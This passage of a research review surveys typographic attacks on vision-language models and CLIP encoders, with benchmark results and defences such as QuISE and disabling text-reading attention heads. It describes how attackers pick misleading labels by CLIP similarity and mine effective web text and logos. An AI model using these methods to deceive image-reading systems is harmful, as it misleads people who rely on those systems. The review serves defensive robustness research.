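This is good evidence that the attack text works on models built after the Boston group published it, but weaker evidence that anyone can produce such text by following the method. Lu and colleagues describe the collection as an existing benchmark, which suggests that they reused the original text, and they don't say whether it consists of bare labels or labels with supporting sentences. Qraitem and colleagues' 2024 release also lacked the attack-generation code.

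*Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) independently supports choosing a label similar to the picture. Wang, Zhao and Larson compared CLIP's vector for each picture with its vectors for 579 one-word ImageNet labels, then printed the closest wrong label on the picture, without asking a model for suggestions. They allowed each word only once per set of pictures, because someone checking the images would soon notice the same word on all of them. Even with this restriction, choosing words by similarity raised the attack's success against CLIP by 21% over random choice.

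Wang and colleagues also tried giving the hardest pictures the words that worked best on average. This did about as well as random choice, so under the no-repeat rule a word's fit with the picture mattered more than its average effectiveness. Some of the best matches were words a person would not think of. For example, CLIP's similarity scores led to "sidewinder", a kind of snake, for one picture of a pizza, and the attack succeeded.

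The words chosen with CLIP also transferred to InstructBLIP. Wang and colleagues put them in a white band above the picture, as the Boston group had done, and asked InstructBLIP to choose between the true label and the word shown. Random words lowered its accuracy from 62% to 49%, which is about chance for two options. Similar words lowered it from 63% to 39%, which is below chance, so the text was biasing the model towards the wrong answer. These tests used ImageNet, which covers a much wider range of things than the Boston datasets, so the advantage of a well-chosen label extends beyond narrow categories.

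### Unrelated words on real photographs

Results for commercial models look far better when the misleading word is unrelated to the object. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,162 photographs of objects with a handwritten sticky note beside them. Nine people took the pictures in homes, shops and streets, and the collection covers 660 kinds of object and 206 attack words. For comparison, the team made a copy of each picture with the writing covered in the note's own colour. The models then had to choose between the object and the word.

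| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, the version LLaVA uses | 99.2% | 33.9% | 65.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 39.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 40.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2.7 |

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that LVLMs inherit the weakness from their visual encoders and that a larger language model can partly make up for it. The three LLaVA models support the second point, since they share an encoder and the largest lost far less accuracy than the other two. The encoder must therefore pass on enough information for a good language model to recover the right answer. But size alone is a poor predictor of accuracy loss. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA did no better than the 7-billion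 one, and the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision lost twice as many points as LLaVA 34B.

The evidence about encoders is also mixed. In a test of 99 CLIP-like models, accuracy fell by 26 points on average. Training data made a large difference, with one encoder design scoring anywhere from 68% to 92% on the attacked photographs depending on its training set. Encoders that divide a picture into smaller squares were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because small squares make letters easier to read. But a more robust encoder is apparently not enough to make an LVLM robust. In the same study, replacing LLaVA's encoder with one that had done better on these photographs, while keeping the language model and training the same, did not clearly improve robustness and reduced general performance.

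Westerhoff and colleagues also erased the handwriting and typed the same words in its place. The LVLMs lost roughly as much accuracy as they had with the handwriting, which supports using digitally added text, as the Boston test did, in place of real writing.

However, GPT-4o's loss of less than three points is little evidence that it resists self-generated attacks. A note reading "taxi" next to a clock is a very implausible label, and GPT-4V already resisted most random labels in 2024. Resistance to such labels does not necessarily carry over to self-generated text. GPT-4.1-mini was right on 99% of the photographs with handwritten notes but on only 55% of the pictures with self-generated text.

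### Models from late 2025 and 2026

GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, appears to be the newest commercial model with a published score on self-generated typographic attacks. Tests of later models cover related problems instead.

*Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) introduced RIO-Bench, which pairs questions about the same scene so that the model has to read the text to answer one and ignore it to answer the other. A model that never read text could score perfectly on a test of typographic attacks, but it would be useless for road signs or receipts. Waseda and colleagues found that recent large vision-language models and existing defences both fail to balance the two demands.

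Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested several recent open models on the benchmark's attacked questions in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*. Without a defence, Qwen3-VL 8B scored 70.1%, InternVL3.5 8B scored 58.2% and Gemma 3 12B scored 48.2%. The larger InternVL3.5 14B scored only 53.1%, which is another reason to doubt that larger models are reliably more robust, although a fair comparison would also need each model's score on the same questions without misleading text.

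Two other tests cover newer commercial models but do not use misleading labels. *MVI-Bench* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses mirrors, optical illusions and objects that resemble other things. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues overlaid two texts, one sharply outlined and one softly shaded. Models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 could transcribe the outlined text but almost never the shaded one, which people read easily.

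### Why written words have so much influence

The Boston group next looked for misleading material that nobody would think to write. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) extracted about 87,000 pieces of text and graphics from a large collection of web images and discarded any text that exactly matched a category name. They pasted each remaining piece onto pictures from other categories, counted how often the model switched to the answer they wanted, and kept the pieces that worked best. Ten pictures per category were enough to find effective pieces.

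Misspellings such as "senors" made models classify people as seniors, and "J^P^N" made them place a photograph in Japan. Brown logos without text pushed predictions towards "brown hair". Success rates reached 90% for single pieces of text or graphics and nearly 100% for some combinations of the two. Pieces found with one model kept up to 90% of their effect on another. An attack counted as successful only if the model still classified the picture correctly with a blank patch in the same place, so the covering of details in the picture cannot explain the results.

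Qraitem and colleagues also trace the problem to training captions that repeat words visible in the image. Logos work similarly, because the web contains so many pictures of them. On this account, text attacks exploit a reliance on visible text that was useful during training, and more training on the same kind of data could strengthen it. Consistent with this, Westerhoff and colleagues found that an encoder trained on the smaller version of the DataComp dataset scored 80% on their attacked photographs, while one trained on the larger version scored 68%. DataComp's creators filtered the data for quality, but Qraitem and colleagues found that models trained on it were only slightly more robust to web artifacts.

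Models that read text better can therefore be easier to mislead, but they aren't always. In Lu and colleagues' test, an original OpenAI version of CLIP scored about 32% on the pictures with self-generated text, above all three open LVLMs. The question formats differ, so the ranking is only suggestive. GPT-4.1-mini, which surely reads text better than CLIP, scored higher than all of them.

It is less clear whether models respond to the meaning of a word or mostly to the look of its letters. The success of "senors" suggests a similar appearance can be enough. In *Textural or Textual*, Wang and Ma (2025) built a dataset to separate the two, with some word pairs that mean the same but look different and others that look alike but differ in meaning.

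Lu and colleagues' experiments show that the text's meaning has at least some influence. On their 600 attacked pictures, changing the text's appearance, for example by blurring or rotating it, raised average accuracy from 57% to 65%. Changing or removing its meaning raised accuracy to 87%, almost the 89% for clean pictures. Some of those changes, such as deleting the word, also removed its appearance, so this comparison alone cannot separate the two effects. A second experiment is more informative because every picture in it still contained a word. Words that offered a wrong answer to the question lowered accuracy, while words irrelevant to the question had little effect, whether or not they fitted the picture.

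### Telling the model about the text

The simplest defence is to tell the model to ignore any writing in the image. Qraitem and colleagues tried this on four models in 2024. GPT-4V recovered the most accuracy and LLaVA recovered a little, but neither regained the accuracy it had without an attack. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 did worse with the instruction than without it. The researchers think these two could not carry out the instruction. Mentioning the text may even have drawn more attention to it.

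Longer prompts worked better against random words. Cheng and colleagues used prompts that bring out more detail about the image, which reduced the loss of performance from 42.07% to 13.90%. The Boston group adapted the idea for web artifacts by having LLaVA describe any text or logos in the image. This lowered attack success by up to 15% and helped least against graphics that contained no text.

The same approach helped very little against self-generated text. Lu and colleagues tested a version in which the model first inspects suspicious text or logos and then answers. It raised InternVL3.5's accuracy by 11 points on the photographs with handwritten notes. On self-generated text, it raised the three open models' accuracy by two to six points and lowered GPT-4.1-mini's by four.

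A plausible reason for the difference is that a model can easily identify the word "taxi" beside a clock as irrelevant. If the text names a similar aircraft, detecting the text doesn't help much, because the model must still identify the aircraft in the picture, which is difficult even without the text. Defences that rely on the model's own judgement are likely to be weakest where that judgement is already uncertain, and an attack with a well-chosen deceiving class exploits this uncertainty.

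### Editing the picture

Lu and colleagues' own defence, QuISE, changes the text before the model gives its final answer. It needs no retraining or access to the model's internals, so it can also protect closed models.

The target model first lists the text it can read, and a separate text-recognition program locates it. The model then selects the pieces that might affect its answer. QuISE replaces those pieces with words that the model has judged irrelevant to both the question and the picture. It does this twice, with different words, and puts the question to the model again for each edited picture. If *y*₀ is the answer for the original picture, and *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the answers for the edited ones, the final answer is

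$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} y_1 & \text{if } y_1 = y_2 \text{ and both are valid} \\ y_0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second edit is meant to protect legitimate reading. If someone asks for the price on a label and QuISE has replaced the price, the model will probably give two different answers or none. QuISE then uses the original picture, where the price is still visible.

Results on the self-generated text were much better than with prompting:

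| Model | No defence | Prompt to inspect the text | QuISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 17.1% | 19.0% | 63.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 11.3% | 14.4% | 54.2% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 4.5% | 10.7% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 54.8% | 50.8% | 76.7% |

Across all three collections, QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors the attacks had caused and introduced errors in about 1% or less of the answers that had stayed correct under attack. When three of the models were tested on about 3,000 clean pictures with questions that required no reading, QuISE did not make any correct answer wrong.

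QuISE lowers the model's score on questions that depend on text in the image. On 1,000 questions that can only be answered by reading such text, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its normal score with QuISE, compared with only 40% when it used a single edit and no check for agreement. Even a loss of one-fifth would be serious for a system that reads documents. Presumably the two edited pictures sometimes lead the model to the same wrong guess. QuISE also needs several extra calls to the model for each question, which makes it slower and more expensive.

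### Switching off the parts that read

Another group of defences alters the visual encoder. An encoder like CLIP's contains many attention heads, which each gather information from selected parts of the picture. If a few heads process most of the text in a picture, switching them off might remove the text's influence and leave the rest of the encoder's vision intact. *Dyslexify* does this in CLIP, and it also works against plausible labels. In Lu and colleagues' test, it raised the accuracy of one open version of CLIP on the self-generated text from 24% to 57%.

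Liu and colleagues' method finds the reading heads faster and without labelled pictures. They add text at known places to 1,280 images and examine what each head collects. Suppose a head gives weight *A_ij* to patch *j* when it updates position *i*, and let *V_j*(*u*) be how strongly patch *j* carries some feature *u*. The total amount of the feature that the head collects is

$$F_i(u) = \sum_j A_{ij}\, V_j(u)$$

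and the effect of slightly raising the head's attention to patch *j* (through *s_ij*, its score before the weights are normalised) is

$$\frac{\partial F_i(u)}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij}\,\bigl(V_j(u) - F_i(u)\bigr)$$

This is large when the head already attends to the patch and the patch carries more of the feature than the head's weighted average. Nobody knows in advance which features represent writing, so Liu and colleagues try many random directions for *u* and compare the average positive effect in patches with and without text. Heads for which this average is clearly larger in patches with text count as reading heads. The search takes less than a minute on one processor and does not slow down question answering afterwards.

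Liu and colleagues' method raised the accuracy of one of the larger CLIP models from 53% to 76% on Azuma and Matsui's photographs of tagged objects. The model chose the written word about 15% of the time, down from 42%. Liu and colleagues reported that accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than one percentage point. On average, their method also beat *Dyslexify* and Azuma and Matsui's defence on each of four sets of attacked images.

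The benefit was far smaller in complete LVLMs than in CLIP, although Liu and colleagues call the improvements substantial. On RIO-Bench's attacked questions, Qwen3-VL 8B improved from 70.1% to 71.7%. Gemma 3 4B gained 1.7 points, the most of any model tested, and InternVL3.5 14B showed no measurable gain. The gains are probably small because an LVLM passes vectors for every image patch to its language model, which may still be able to read the words after a few heads have stopped responding to them. Accuracy on RIO-Bench's clean questions changed by less than one point either way. Questions that require reading would be a harder test, because a head that responds to a false label probably also helps the model read a genuine sign.

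Waseda and colleagues train a model on RIO-Bench's paired questions to teach it when to use text and when to ignore it. This addresses the conflict between robustness and reading more directly than switching off heads does, but it requires access to the model and further training, so users of closed models can't apply it.
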